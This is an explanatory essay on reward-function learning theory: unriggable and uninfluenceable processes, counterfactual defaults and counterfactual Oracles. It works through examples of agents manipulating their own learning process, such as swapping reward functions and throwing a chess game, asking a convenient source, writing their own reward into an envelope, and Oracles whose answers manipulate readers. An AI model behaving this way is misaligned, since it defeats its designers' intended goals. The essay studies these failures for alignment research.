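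In the first three rows, the child has an even chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent they ask. Unriggability depends only on these chances. Uninfluenceability also depends on how the parents' answers are correlated, and therefore on an answer the child will never hear.

The same post describes unriggability as an algebraic condition on the learning process, whereas uninfluenceability is about learning independent facts. The two properties nearly coincide if the set of possible environments is large enough, but a given agent with a given prior can have one without the other.

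### Average effects and individual effects

Medical statistics has a similar distinction. A drug's *individual treatment effect* is the difference between how one patient would fare with the drug and without it. Its *average treatment effect* is the mean of these differences over all patients. A drug that helps half its patients and harms the other half by the same amount has an average effect of zero, even though it affects every patient.

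Ryan Carey, whom the 2020 paper thanks in its acknowledgements, suggested using this distinction. He did so in a comment on a post by Armstrong (2020), *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, and offered it as "one guess". On his reading, an uninfluenceable process is like a treatment with no effect on any individual, and an unriggable process is like a treatment with no effect on average. (He wrote "riggability" in the second case, but he must have meant its absence.)

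Carey's comment is about the effect of $D$ on $R$. The post compares the 2020 paper with a framework by Everitt and Hutter, in which $D$ is the data that inform the agent about its reward function, $R$. The suggestion is easier to test if we take the agent's choice of action as the treatment. In the parents example, each world is then a patient, and the treatment is asking the mother instead of the father:

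| World | Career learnt from the mother | Career learnt from the father | Effect on the probability of banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB | Banker | Banker | 0 |
| BD | Banker | Doctor | +1 |
| DB | Doctor | Banker | −1 |
| DD | Doctor | Doctor | 0 |

The average effect is $p(BD) - p(DB)$, which is zero exactly when the process is unriggable. The effect is zero in every world that might be real only if $p(BD)$ and $p(DB)$ are both zero, which is the condition for an uninfluenceable process. So Carey's guess is right for this example.

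In general, a process is influenceable only if the agent's actions can change which reward function is in fact right, not just the agent's final estimate of it. In the example of the tossed coin, heads makes $R_H$ right and tails makes $R_T$ right. Looking at the coin moves the agent's probability for $R_H$ from 1/2 to 1 if it shows heads, and from 1/2 to 0 if it shows tails. The process is still uninfluenceable, because the coin has already settled which reward function is right. The distinction makes no difference in the child's case, because the child treats whatever answer it gets as final.

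The medical comparison also shows why influence is harder to detect than rigging. A patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so a researcher can observe only one of the two outcomes needed to measure the drug's effect on that patient. *Causal modelling without counterfactuals and individualised effects* (2024) notes that statisticians call this the "fundamental problem of causal inference".

Suppose a researcher sends each of many children to one parent, chosen at random, and records the answers. If mothers say "banker" more often than fathers do, the records will show it. But if mothers and fathers each say it half the time, the records will look the same whether the two parents in each family always agree, always disagree or answer independently. To tell these cases apart, the researcher would have to question both parents in the same family, or know something about how they reached their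 opinions.

### Losing at chess on purpose

An agent can influence an unriggable process enough to reverse its goal completely. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess, where a coin toss decides its side. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white and receives the reward function $R_{\text{white}}$, which is 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and receives $R_{\text{black}} = 1 - R_{\text{white}}$. Before the toss, the agent can do nothing or take an action called "inv", which swaps the reward functions without swapping the sides.

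The agent has an even chance of receiving either reward function, whether or not it swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent is rewarded when its opponent wins. Armstrong and colleagues point out that it is much easier to lose a competitive game deliberately than to win it, so the agent swaps the reward functions and then loses on purpose.

Suppose there are no draws, and the agent would win half its games if it tried but can always lose on purpose. It expects a reward of 1/2 if it leaves the reward functions alone and 1 if it swaps them. The swap lowers its expected score from 1/2 to 0 according to the reward function that the original rules assign to its side.

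Unriggability doesn't prevent this because it fixes only the average of the reward functions the agent might receive. Here that average is $\tfrac12 R_{\text{white}} + \tfrac12 R_{\text{black}}$, which equals 1/2 for every possible game, so winning and losing are worth the same under it. The agent's value depends on which reward function it has in which game, and the swap changes that pairing without changing the average.

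An unriggable process guarantees that the best policy never sacrifices reward with certainty. This guarantee doesn't help in the chess example, where the two reward functions always add up to 1, so no game can score lower than another on both.

The chess agent's process is influenceable for the same reason as that of a child whose parents always disagree. If the coin will land heads, the agent receives $R_{\text{white}}$ if it does nothing and $R_{\text{black}}$ if it takes the action "inv". If the coin will land tails, the reverse is true. No rule can therefore assign a single reward function to either world. In Carey's terms, the swap has the largest possible effect in both worlds, and the effects cancel out.

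We can treat the result of the coin toss as already settled but unknown, even before anyone tosses the coin. *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) justifies this with a theorem about partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), which are environments whose underlying state the agent sees only in part. For any finite number of turns, any POMDP is counterfactually equivalent to one in which all the uncertainty lies in the starting state. When two environments are counterfactually equivalent, what the agent would have seen if it had acted differently is the same in both.

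Armstrong had described a similar problem earlier, in the cake-or-death case where a trusted source is about to announce that the hard option is the moral one. There too, the agent's average values stay the same while their connection with other facts changes. A reader of *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* objected that the announcement is no different from ordinary bad news, since an agent told that an action will bring it 0.1 rather than 1 doesn't wish it had never found out. That holds for an agent with fixed values, because the action would have brought only 0.1 anyway. But the AI in the post scores the outcome by the values it ends up with, which depend on what it has heard. A reply in the same thread said that expected evidence is conserved for statements that mix facts with values only if the designers build that in.

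### Asking an infant

An agent can also exploit an unriggable process by choosing a convenient source over a good one. In an example from *Reward function learning*, a robot doesn't know whether it should cook or wash. It can ask an adult in one place or an infant, who answers at random, in another. The four possible pairs of adult and infant answers are equally likely, and the robot treats the first answer it gets as final.

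Before asking, the robot gives cooking and washing a probability of 1/2 each. Either answer will make it certain, and it can't predict which answer it will get, so the process is unriggable. But the robot has no reason to prefer asking the adult, so if the infant is closer, it will ask the infant.

By contrast, a rule that defines the right task as the one the adult would name is uninfluenceable, because $\eta$ can assign to each of the four worlds the task the adult would name there. Under this rule, the infant's answer would leave the robot as uncertain as before, so the robot would ask the adult.

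Armstrong and colleagues measured how much reward an agent loses by such a choice in a small gridworld, a simulated environment made of squares. The agent can collect money, worth 10 under the banker's reward function, or a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor's. Each turn reduces the reward by 0.1 under both. The father is one square from the start and the mother is two squares away on the other side, so asking the father and then collecting the right object takes three turns, while doing the same with the mother takes five.

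When all four parent worlds are equally likely, the agent asks its father because he is closer. Half the time it becomes a banker and earns 9.7, and half the time a doctor and earns 0.7. Its expected reward is 5.2, compared with 5.0 for asking its mother.

Suppose, though, that the mother's answer is the correct one, as it is in the experiment. The agent's expected reward by that standard is then

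$$\tfrac14(9.7 + 0.7 - 0.3 - 0.3) = 2.45$$

The two negative terms come from the worlds where the parents disagree. In those worlds, the agent collects an object that is worth nothing under the correct reward function and still incurs the penalty for three turns. It saves two turns, worth 0.2, but loses more than half of the 5.0 it would have earned by asking its mother.

If the parents always agree, asking the father is the right thing to do, and it really earns 5.2. In both cases, the agent behaves the same way, hears the same answers equally often, and calculates the same expected reward. It can't discover the problem by checking its own results, because it scores them by the reward function the father gave it.

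This is arguably not manipulation, since the agent faithfully follows a learning process that gives both parents equal authority. If the designers had no preference between the parents, the agent would be right to ask the closer one, and its reward of 5.2 would be genuine. The loss appears only because the designers had a particular source in mind but wrote a rule that doesn't specify it. Checking whether the process is uninfluenceable would have exposed this omission, because the designers would have had to say which career is right when the parents disagree.

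### Tossing a coin instead of waiting

An agent might not even need another person to ask. Suppose a robot has eight hours of work ahead, four before midday and four after. At midday its owner will decide whether it should spend the day cooking or tidying, and the robot considers each equally likely. It earns a reward of 1 for each hour spent on the right task. Its learning process also lets the robot settle the question by tossing a coin, and whichever comes first, the toss or the owner's decision, is final.

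If the robot waits for its owner to decide, it has to guess its task in the morning, so it earns an expected 2 then and 4 in the afternoon, for a total of 6. If it tosses the coin at once, it knows its task from the start and expects to earn 8, so it tosses the coin. The process is unriggable because both policies give cooking and tidying an even chance. But the coin matches what the owner would have decided only half the time. Judged by the owner's decision, the robot's expected reward is 4 if it tosses the coin and 6 if it waits.

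This has the same structure as the parents example, with the owner and the coin in place of the mother and the father. The process is influenceable because the coin might not match the owner's decision. It would be uninfluenceable if something guaranteed that they matched, but the robot's experience would be the same either way.

A technical note, *Counterfactuals on POMDP*, makes the difference precise with two environments. In each, the agent can take one of two actions, and each action has two possible outcomes. We can think of the actions as waiting and tossing a coin. In one environment, the outcome is random and is determined after the agent acts. In the other, a hidden starting state has already fixed the outcome of each action, and both actions would lead to the same outcome.

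Each history has the same probability in both environments, so the agent can't tell them apart by acting and observing. They differ only in what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. If the agent has tossed the coin and seen outcome 1, the probability that waiting would have led to outcome 0 is 1/2 in the environment where chance decides and 0 in the environment with the hidden state. A learning process that accepts either outcome is therefore uninfluenceable only in the environment with the hidden state.

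The robot's preference for an early decision doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. Let $W(R)$ be the most that an agent could expect to earn if it knew from now on that $R$ was right. For any fixed policy, the expected reward is linear in $R$. $W$ is the maximum of these linear functions over all policies, so it is convex, and therefore

$$\tfrac12 W(R_1) + \tfrac12 W(R_2) \;\geq\; W\!\left(\tfrac12 R_1 + \tfrac12 R_2\right)$$

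The left side is the reward the agent expects if it is about to become certain, with an even chance of either reward function. The right side is the reward it expects if it stays undecided. For the robot in the morning, these are 8 and 4. Becoming certain never lowers the agent's expected reward, apart from any reward lost in getting there, and usually raises it.

If a process is unriggable, the agent can't change the mean of what it learns, but it may still be able to change the variance. *Learning and manipulating learning* makes this point about the agent that can look at a coin: it can't change its expected reward function, but it can change how uncertain it remains. If the agent gives a reward function probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 1/4 when the agent is evenly split and 0 when it is certain.

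Designers often want an agent to reduce the variance, as it does when it asks a useful question. Under an uninfluenceable process, the agent can become more certain only by getting evidence about something that its actions don't change. The robot with the coin, by contrast, becomes completely certain without learning anything about what its owner wants.

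## When are unriggable and uninfluenceable equivalent?

The robot that can toss a coin instead of waiting for its owner can't tell from its actions and observations whether its learning process is influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues prove more generally that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one under which the agent expects the same observations and the same reward function. They conclude that the two properties are equivalent if the set of possible environments is large enough. How reassuring this is depends on what those environments are like.

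### Theorem 4

Let $\rho$ be a learning process that is unriggable for a prior $\xi$ over a set of environments $\mathcal{M}$. Theorem 4 states that there is another learning process $\rho'$, and a set of environments $\mathcal{M}'$ with a prior $\xi'$, such that:

- $P(o \mid h_m a, \xi) = P(o \mid h_m a, \xi')$ for every history $h_m$, action $a$ and observation $o$
- $e_\rho(h_n) = e_{\rho'}(h_n)$ for every complete history $h_n$
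- $\rho'$ is uninfluenceable for $\xi'$

The set $\mathcal{M}'$ can always be the set of all deterministic environments, which leave nothing to chance once the agent has chosen its actions.

A policy's value depends only on the observation probabilities and the expected reward function. Every policy therefore has the same value under $\rho'$ as under $\rho$, so the same policies are optimal.

The $\rho'$ in the theorem may give individual reward functions different probabilities than $\rho$ does, and sometimes it must. Suppose the child could also ask a careers adviser, who always recommends a combined career with the reward function $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$. If each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", the expected reward function is the same whomever the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But the probability of the combined function is 1 if the child asks the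 adviser and 0 if it asks a parent. In an uninfluenceable process, this probability can't depend on whom the child asks, on any set of environments. After the adviser's recommendation, $\rho'$ therefore has to give $R_B$ and $R_D$ probability $\tfrac12$ each.

A riggable process has no uninfluenceable counterpart. If it had one, the two processes would have the same observation probabilities and expected reward functions, and so the same sum in Definition 3. That sum doesn't depend on the policy for an uninfluenceable process, so it wouldn't depend on the policy for the riggable one either, which contradicts its being riggable. A process is therefore unriggable exactly when it has an uninfluenceable counterpart.

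Armstrong and colleagues call the difference between the expected reward functions under two policies an "algebraic obstruction". For a child who knows it lives in world BD, the difference between asking its mother and asking its father is $R_B - R_D$, and no choice of environments will remove it. The theorem shows that if all such differences are zero, some choice of environments makes the learning process uninfluenceable.

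The phrase "large enough" can mislead. With two parents, two possible answers and one question, the worlds BB, BD, DB and DD are the only deterministic environments, but the child's process is still influenceable when all four are equally likely. In this case, the theorem provides a different learning process on the same four worlds.

### Building the counterpart

A deterministic environment fixes what the agent will observe after every possible sequence of actions. With two actions and two observations, there are 4 such environments for one round, 64 for two rounds and 16,384 for three. The number of complete histories grows much more slowly, from 4 to 16 to 64. Armstrong and colleagues point out that this difference usually leaves plenty of freedom in assigning reward functions to environments.

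The prior $\xi'$ treats each observation as a separate draw. Whenever the agent might take an action, $\xi$ gives a probability to each observation that could follow. The probability of a deterministic environment under $\xi'$ is the product of the probabilities of its observations after every action the agent might take, including those it never takes. This removes any dependence between the observations that follow different actions, but the agent can't detect the change because it only sees the observations that follow the actions it takes.

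Each environment then needs a reward function. Because $\rho$ is unriggable, the agent has a well-defined expected reward function at every history, and each new observation moves it by a step

$$\tau(h_m a o) = e_\rho(h_m a o, \xi) - e_\rho(h_m, \xi)$$

The reward function for an environment $\mu$ is the agent's initial expectation plus all the steps that $\mu$ could cause:

$$\eta'(\mu) = e_\rho(h_0, \xi) + \sum_{h} \tau(h)$$

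Here $h$ runs over every non-empty history that $\mu$ could produce, one for each sequence of up to $n$ actions.

Suppose the agent has reached a complete history $h_n$. The steps along its path add up to $e_\rho(h_n) - e_\rho(h_0, \xi)$, because each begins where the previous one ended. The other steps belong to actions the agent didn't take. It has learnt nothing about the replies to those actions, since $\xi'$ draws them separately, so for an unriggable process these steps still average to zero. The average of $\eta'$ over the environments that are still possible is therefore $e_\rho(h_n)$, as the theorem requires. If $\rho$ were riggable, the steps after some action would not average to zero, and this equality would fail.

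### The two parents

When the four worlds are equally likely, the child starts with the expected reward function $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$. Hearing "banker" from either parent moves it to $R_B$, a step of $\tfrac12 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$. Hearing "doctor" causes the opposite step. The reward function for each world includes the steps from both parents' answers, though the child will hear only one of them:

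| World | Reward function under $\eta'$ | Reward on every history |
|---|---|---|
| BB | $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$ | 14.5 |
| BD | $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ | 5.5 |
| DB | $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ | 5.5 |
| DD | $\tfrac32 R_D - \tfrac12 R_B$ | −3.5 |

If the child asks its mother and hears "banker", worlds BB and BD remain, and they are equally likely:

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D\right) + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D\right) = R_B$$

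The original process made the child certain of $R_B$ at this point. Under the counterpart, the child is still evenly split between two other reward functions whose average is $R_B$.

World BB now has a strange reward function, which penalizes the child for success in medicine and can give more reward than a banker could ever get under $R_B$. Some strangeness of this kind is unavoidable on these four worlds, because ordinary mixtures of $R_B$ and $R_D$ would bring back the contradiction over world BD that made the original process influenceable. The construction avoids this by giving one career a negative weight in some worlds.

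The counterpart isn't unique. Armstrong and colleagues give a second solution, with $2R_B$ for BB, $2R_D$ for DD, and zero for the two worlds where the parents disagree. Any reward function $X$ works for those two worlds, provided that BB gets $2R_B - X$ and DD gets $2R_D - X$, so designers can't use the theorem to find out which career is right when the parents disagree.

The construction also does not depend on how the parents' answers are correlated. It produces the same table whether the parents always agree, always disagree or answer independently, as long as each says "banker" half the time. The process for parents who always agree was already uninfluenceable, but the construction still gives it a counterpart that differs from it. The 2020 paper notes that this can happen.

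### A ghost with an opinion

In 2021 Armstrong offered a simpler counterpart that needs no strange reward functions. A ghost has its own opinion about which career the child should follow. Once the child has decided which parent to ask, the ghost possesses that parent and gives its own answer. There are now only two environments, one where the ghost favours banking and the reward function is $R_B$, and one where it favours medicine and the reward function is $R_D$. The child cannot affect which one it is in.

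For the ghost to be a true counterpart, the child must hear each answer with the same probability as before. The probability that the ghost favours banking must therefore equal both the mother's chance of saying "banker" and the father's. This is possible exactly when those two chances are equal, that is, when the process is unriggable.

Armstrong adds that parents who had settled the matter beforehand would work as well as a ghost. The child would then have the prior under which its parents always agree. Ryan Carey suggested a medical analogy in a comment on Armstrong's comparison of formalisms. In those terms, the ghost replaces a treatment whose effects on different patients cancel out with a treatment that affects no one.

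We can get an uninfluenceable process here either by keeping the four equally likely worlds and giving them peculiar reward functions, or by keeping the reward functions and changing which worlds the child believes in. The ghost's version is much easier to understand, but it isn't always available, because it reproduces the probability of each reward function, which is impossible in the careers adviser example.

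If the parents are in fact independent, a child who believes in the ghost is wrong about its world, but it never finds out because it asks only once.

### Answers already on paper

In a variant in the 2020 paper, both parents write down their answers before the child chooses which parent to follow. The child reads both answers only after choosing. The four possible pairs of answers are equally likely, and the answer of the parent not chosen does not affect what the child learns.

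A child in world BD now knows that it is in world BD. It has learnt $R_B$ if it chose its mother and $R_D$ if it chose its father. With only the original four worlds, no $\eta$ can reproduce this even on average, because it would have to assign BD two different reward functions and there is no other world to average BD with.

The theorem still applies, because the set of deterministic environments has grown. Each environment assigns one of the four pairs of answers to each of the child's two choices, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 environments. $\xi'$ gives each a probability of 1/16, including the 12 in which the child's choice changes what its parents have *already written*.

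The forecasts are still correct because the impossible environments offset one another. In one, choosing the mother reveals BD and choosing the father reveals BB. In another, choosing the mother reveals BB and choosing the father reveals BD. Together, they ensure that the probability of each pair of answers doesn't depend on which parent is chosen.

The reward functions follow the earlier pattern. In four of the environments, the child would learn "banker" whichever parent it chose, and the reward function is $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$. In four more, it would learn "doctor" either way, and the reward function is $\tfrac32 R_D - \tfrac12 R_B$. The remaining eight have the even mixture. If the child chooses its father and finds that both sheets read "banker", four environments remain possible. Two have $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$ and two have the mixture, so the average is $R_B$, as it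 should be.

*Learning and manipulating learning* briefly mentions that the set of environments may need to include "impossible" ones. In this variant, impossible environments make up three quarters of the child's prior. A reader of the post suspected that if a reward function can be influenced, a prior under which it can't be must rest on odd assumptions about the environment, and that the agent might then behave unsafely or wastefully. The reader had looked for a clear toy example of this but hadn't found one.

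The odd assumptions come from the written answers. They don't lead to worse behaviour than before, since the child correctly forecasts everything it will see and values each policy as it did under the original process. But they undermine the idea that an uninfluenceable process learns about the outside world. This child is partly learning about what would have been written on its mother's sheet if it had chosen differently, and in reality the same thing would have been written there.

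### The chess agent keeps losing

The theorem also covers the agent that swaps its reward functions before a chess game and then loses on purpose. Armstrong and colleagues don't work this case out, so the calculation below applies their construction to their example.

Label each world with two letters. The first is how the coin lands if the agent leaves its reward functions alone, and the second is how it lands if the agent swaps them. Since $R_{\text{white}}$ and $R_{\text{black}}$ always add up to 1, the agent's initial expected reward function is the constant 1/2. The opponent's moves carry no news about the reward function, so only the coin contributes any steps:

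| World | Initial expectation plus steps | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| HH | $\tfrac12 + (R_{\text{white}} - \tfrac12) + (R_{\text{black}} - \tfrac12)$ | $\tfrac12$ |
| HT | $\tfrac12 + (R_{\text{white}} - \tfrac12) + (R_{\text{white}} - \tfrac12)$ | $2R_{\text{white}} - \tfrac12$ |
| TH | $\tfrac12 + (R_{\text{black}} - \tfrac12) + (R_{\text{black}} - \tfrac12)$ | $2R_{\text{black}} - \tfrac12$ |
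| TT | $\tfrac12 + (R_{\text{black}} - \tfrac12) + (R_{\text{white}} - \tfrac12)$ | $\tfrac12$ |

Each world has probability 1/4. Suppose the agent swaps and the coin lands heads, so that it plays white. Worlds HH and TH remain, and their reward functions average to

$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\left(2R_{\text{black}} - \tfrac12\right) = R_{\text{black}}$$

The agent therefore does better if black wins, so it loses on purpose. It then gets 1/2 if it is in HH and 3/2 if it is in TH, for an average of 1. Without the swap, it would win half its games, for an expected reward of 1/2. So swapping and losing is the best policy for a process that is, by definition, uninfluenceable.

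The agent's choice doesn't affect how an ordinary coin lands, so only HH and TT are actually possible. In both, the counterpart gives a reward of 1/2 whoever wins. The agent's entire reason for losing on purpose comes from HT and TH, the worlds where swapping would change how the coin lands.

Suppose Armstrong's ghost decides in advance which colour should win, then controls the coin so that the agent always ends up with the matching reward function. If the ghost favours white, the coin lands heads when the agent doesn't swap and tails when it does, which is world HT with reward function $R_{\text{white}}$. If the ghost favours black, the world is TH, with $R_{\text{black}}$. Each world has probability 1/2, and the agent's forecasts are the same as with an ordinary coin.

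In this version the agent can't change its goal. If the ghost wants white to win, so does the agent, and the swap only changes which side it plays. The agent arranges to play black and plays badly so that white wins. Nobody would call that manipulation, even though every move is the same as in the original example, where the agent reversed its own goal. The two cases differ only in what the coin would have done if the agent had chosen otherwise.

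Theorem 4 requires the uninfluenceable counterpart to match what the agent observes, but not what it *would* have observed after a different action. Armstrong's earlier theorem about recasting POMDPs as deterministic environments preserves both. If Theorem 4 required both, only HH and TT would be possible, and the chess process would have no uninfluenceable counterpart.

An uninfluenceable process can easily match the behaviour produced by $\rho$, even if $\rho$ is riggable, because an agent that starts with the fixed compound function $R^\rho$ has nothing left to influence. Theorem 4 shows that when $\rho$ is unriggable, its uninfluenceable counterpart also agrees with it about which reward function to expect after each history, so an agent that has swapped and seen heads still concludes $R_{\text{black}}$.

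For a designer, then, calling a process "uninfluenceable" doesn't rule out any behaviour that an unriggable process would allow. The label is informative only with a prior that correctly describes what the agent's actions can and can't change. With the correct prior for an ordinary coin, the chess process correctly counts as influenceable.

### Finding a diary

Armstrong (2021) argues that if a process is unriggable but influenceable, further true information will usually make it riggable, which is a practical reason to care about the difference.

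Take the four equally likely worlds again, and suppose the child finds its father's diary before asking anyone. The diary raises the probability that the father will say "doctor" from 1/2 to 3/4, and contains nothing about the mother's opinion. Then

$$p(BD) = \tfrac12 \times \tfrac34 = \tfrac38 \qquad p(DB) = \tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac18$$

These were equal before but now differ by 1/4. Asking the mother is still worth 5.5 to the child, but asking the father is worth only $1 + 9 \times \tfrac14 = 3.25$. The child can now push its career towards banking by avoiding its father.

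Now suppose the child finds the ghost's diary instead, and that it raises the probability of "doctor" by the same amount. The child will hear the ghost's opinion whichever parent it asks, so the two probabilities move together:

| | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father |
|---|---|---|
| Before any diary | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After the father's diary | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| After the ghost's diary | 1/4 | 1/4 |

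The news is just as bad for a child who hopes to be a banker, but there is nothing it can do about it.

The two equivalent processes can respond differently to the same kind of news without contradicting the theorem. The theorem matches them only on the histories in the model, and these didn't include a diary. Once we add the father's diary as something the child might read, the original process is riggable and the theorem no longer applies to it.

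It is riggable even before the child opens the diary. Suppose the diary is equally likely to put the father's chance of saying "banker" at 1/4 or at 3/4. A child who reads it and then asks the parent more likely to say "banker" will ask its mother in the first case and its father in the second. That child hears "banker" with probability $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac34 = \tfrac58$, compared with 1/2 for a child who ignores the diary.

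If the child learnt that *both* parents were 3/4 likely to say "doctor", and still thought their answers independent, $p(BD)$ and $p(DB)$ would still be equal, at 3/16 each. But with independent parents this equality would be a coincidence, whereas with the ghost the two probabilities stay equal because both answers have the same cause. The chess agent is in the same position as the child with independent parents. If it learns that the coin lands heads with probability 3/4, it will receive $R_{\text{white}}$ with probability 3/4 if it does nothing and 1/4 if it swaps.

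*Reward function learning* contains an earlier form of the argument, about the robot that can ask either an adult or an infant who answers at random. Suppose the robot already knows that the adult would say "cook". If it gives cooking a probability of 1/2, it can predict that asking the adult will raise this to 1. If it gives cooking a probability of 1, it can predict that asking the infant will lower this to 1/2 on average. So neither probability satisfies conservation of expected evidence for both choices of whom to ask.

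Armstrong wanted a definition that would exclude such cases, roughly "unriggable whatever else the agent might know". He found this hard to express directly, so he defined uninfluenceability using deterministic environments instead. The parents example shows why the two ideas agree. The most the child could learn is exactly which world it lives in. In both BD and DB, the choice of parent decides the career. So the process remains unriggable whatever the child learns only if both worlds have probability zero, which is also the condition for it to be uninfluenceable.

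How much this matters depends on what the agent can find out. Two sources that it can't predict, such as two fair coins, may stay balanced indefinitely. Human opinions are easier to predict because people leave a lot of evidence about what they will say, and a more capable agent will use that evidence better. A process that was unriggable in testing, when the agent couldn't predict any difference between the parents' answers, may become riggable under the same rule for a later agent that can.

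Even the ghost's version is safe only if the learning process takes into account what the ghost's diary reveals. Suppose the child may also ask nobody, in which case a fixed rule gives it the reward function $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$. Before the child finds the diary, asking and not asking lead to the same expected reward function. Afterwards, asking leads on average to $\tfrac14 R_B + \tfrac34 R_D$, worth 3.25, while not asking still leads to the even mixture, worth 5.5. The child therefore asks nobody. To remove this incentive, the rule has to treat the diary as evidence of what the ghost thinks, so that a child who asks nobody also ends up with $\tfrac14 R_B + \tfrac34 R_D$.

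## Can any learning process be made uninfluenceable, and does it help?

When a child's parents disagree about which career is right, there is no fact for the child to discover. The designer of the learning process can create one by choosing a fixed way for the child to behave and defining the right career as the one the child *would* have learnt by behaving that way. Armstrong and colleagues show that this turns any learning process, even a riggable one, into an uninfluenceable one.

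### Notes in an envelope

Suppose we tell a new agent to maximise the reward function that someone wrote down and put in an envelope an hour ago. If the agent obeys, its learning process is uninfluenceable, because it can only find out what was written. If we tell it instead to maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour, the process is highly riggable, because the agent can write its own reward function and put it in the envelope.

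Armstrong and colleagues then change the instruction slightly, telling the agent to maximise the reward function that the envelope would have contained in an hour's time if we had never switched the agent on. This makes the process uninfluenceable again. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but it learns nothing from this about what would otherwise have been there. It may do better to leave the envelope alone, since whatever a person puts in is evidence of what they would have put in anyway.

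Staying switched off is an example of a *default policy*, which designers use to define what the agent would have learnt had it behaved differently. Take any learning process $\rho$ and any default policy $\pi$. For each environment $\mu$, the construction defines

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

For each complete history that could result from following $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, $\rho$ gives a distribution over reward functions. The formula averages these distributions, weighted by the probability of each history, to get the distribution for $\mu$. So $\eta_\pi$ maps environments to distributions over reward functions, which is the kind of rule an uninfluenceable process needs. The agent averages $\eta_\pi$ over its beliefs about the environment in the usual way, which gives it a new learning process, $\rho_\pi$.

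The agent can follow any policy, not just $\pi$, and it scores the history it actually produces with the reward function it would have learned from the hypothetical history. Its actions can't change the hypothetical history.

Theorem 4 also produces an uninfluenceable process, but it must start from an unriggable one and leaves the best policy unchanged. The counterfactual construction can start from any process and is meant to change what the agent does.

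### Choosing the default

In the earlier example, the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor". If the default policy is to ask the mother, the only possible default history is MB, so the right reward function is $R_B$. If the default is to ask the father, the only possible default history is FD, so it is $R_D$.

Under either default, the child can't change its career by choosing whom to ask. Suppose again that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions, and that she is the default. The child now asks its father, ignores his answer and becomes a banker. It gets a reward of 10, whereas the original child got 9.

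But the designers have settled the child's career by choosing the default, and the construction works equally well whichever parent the default picks, so it gives them no basis for choosing. They could use a default that picks a parent at random. In this world, $\eta_\pi$ would then give each career a probability of 1/2, and the child would stay undecided forever because there would be nothing more to find out.

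If the child doesn't know which world it is in, the other parent's answer becomes evidence. Suppose the default is to ask the mother, but the child asks its father and hears "banker". Worlds BB and DB remain, and the mother would have said "banker" only in BB, so

$$P(R_B \mid FB, \rho_\pi) = \frac{p(BB)}{p(BB) + p(DB)}$$

If the parents always agree, this probability is 1, and the father is as good a source as the mother. If all four worlds are equally likely, the probability is 1/2, and the child learns nothing from the father's answer. If the parents always disagree, it is 0, and a child whose father recommends banking becomes a doctor.

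The default policy must also give the agent a chance to learn. Doing nothing is a suitable default for the envelope, because other people fill it in. But a child who doesn't ask anyone gets no advice, so under that default its reward function would be whatever $\rho$ gives in that case.

In the comments on *Reward function learning*, Armstrong proposes using the policy of a pure learning agent, one that learns but doesn't try to maximise anything. He says the challenge is to define this agent. A policy that pursued only knowledge might press people hard for answers. The real agent would never follow that policy, but it would adopt the reward function that people would have named under pressure.

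### How could the agent know?

An agent that has asked its father can't go back and ask its mother first, so to use the construction, it needs some other way to estimate what she would have said.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) makes a parallel proposal and describes when this is possible. The reward function must result from stable causal mechanisms that the agent can learn about, and these must work the same way in the actual world and the hypothetical one. For example, a child who understood how its mother forms opinions could predict her answer without asking. The paper adds that the calculations can require a lot of computing power.

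The estimate also depends on how the designers model chance. Suppose the default policy is for the child to ask the mother, who then decides by tossing a coin. The designers could model this as a single environment in which her answer is random. The formula then gives each career a probability of 1/2. The child can follow the default exactly, hear "banker" and still be undecided, because there is no other environment to rule out.

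If the designers instead use two deterministic environments, one for each answer, the same child becomes certain of $R_B$ when it hears "banker". Each history has the same probability in both models. For the child to learn from its mother's answer, the designers have to model that answer as already fixed but unknown.

An earlier post, *uninfluenceable agents*, includes this step in its definition. It calls a learning process uninfluenceable if the result depends only on the starting state in some counterfactually equivalent environment, meaning one where the agent would have seen the same things as in the original environment, even if it had acted differently.

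### Making the default happen

Designers can avoid some of this guesswork by occasionally carrying out the default policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, apply this idea to an Oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. An Oracle whose goal is to be right, or to gain power, may give answers that manipulate their readers. They therefore propose a *counterfactual Oracle*, which gives the answer that would be right if nobody read it.

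With some small probability, an *erasure event* $E$ occurs. Nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. If no erasure occurs, the Oracle gets no reward, and people read its answer after it has shut down. Its reward is

$$I_E \times S(F, o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, $F$ is the quantity to predict, and $o$ is the Oracle's answer. $S$ is a proper scoring rule, under which the best answer is the expected value of $F$. One such rule is $-(F - o)^2$. Since only erased answers earn anything, the best answer is the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads it. Armstrong and colleagues count this design as a version of their construction.

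The Oracle can learn from erasures because they really happen. In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the prediction, the profits ranged from 25 down to 0. If people read it, the company's profit became 70% of its original value plus 60% of the prediction. For example, if a company would have made 6 and the Oracle predicted 6, it made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 once people read the prediction.

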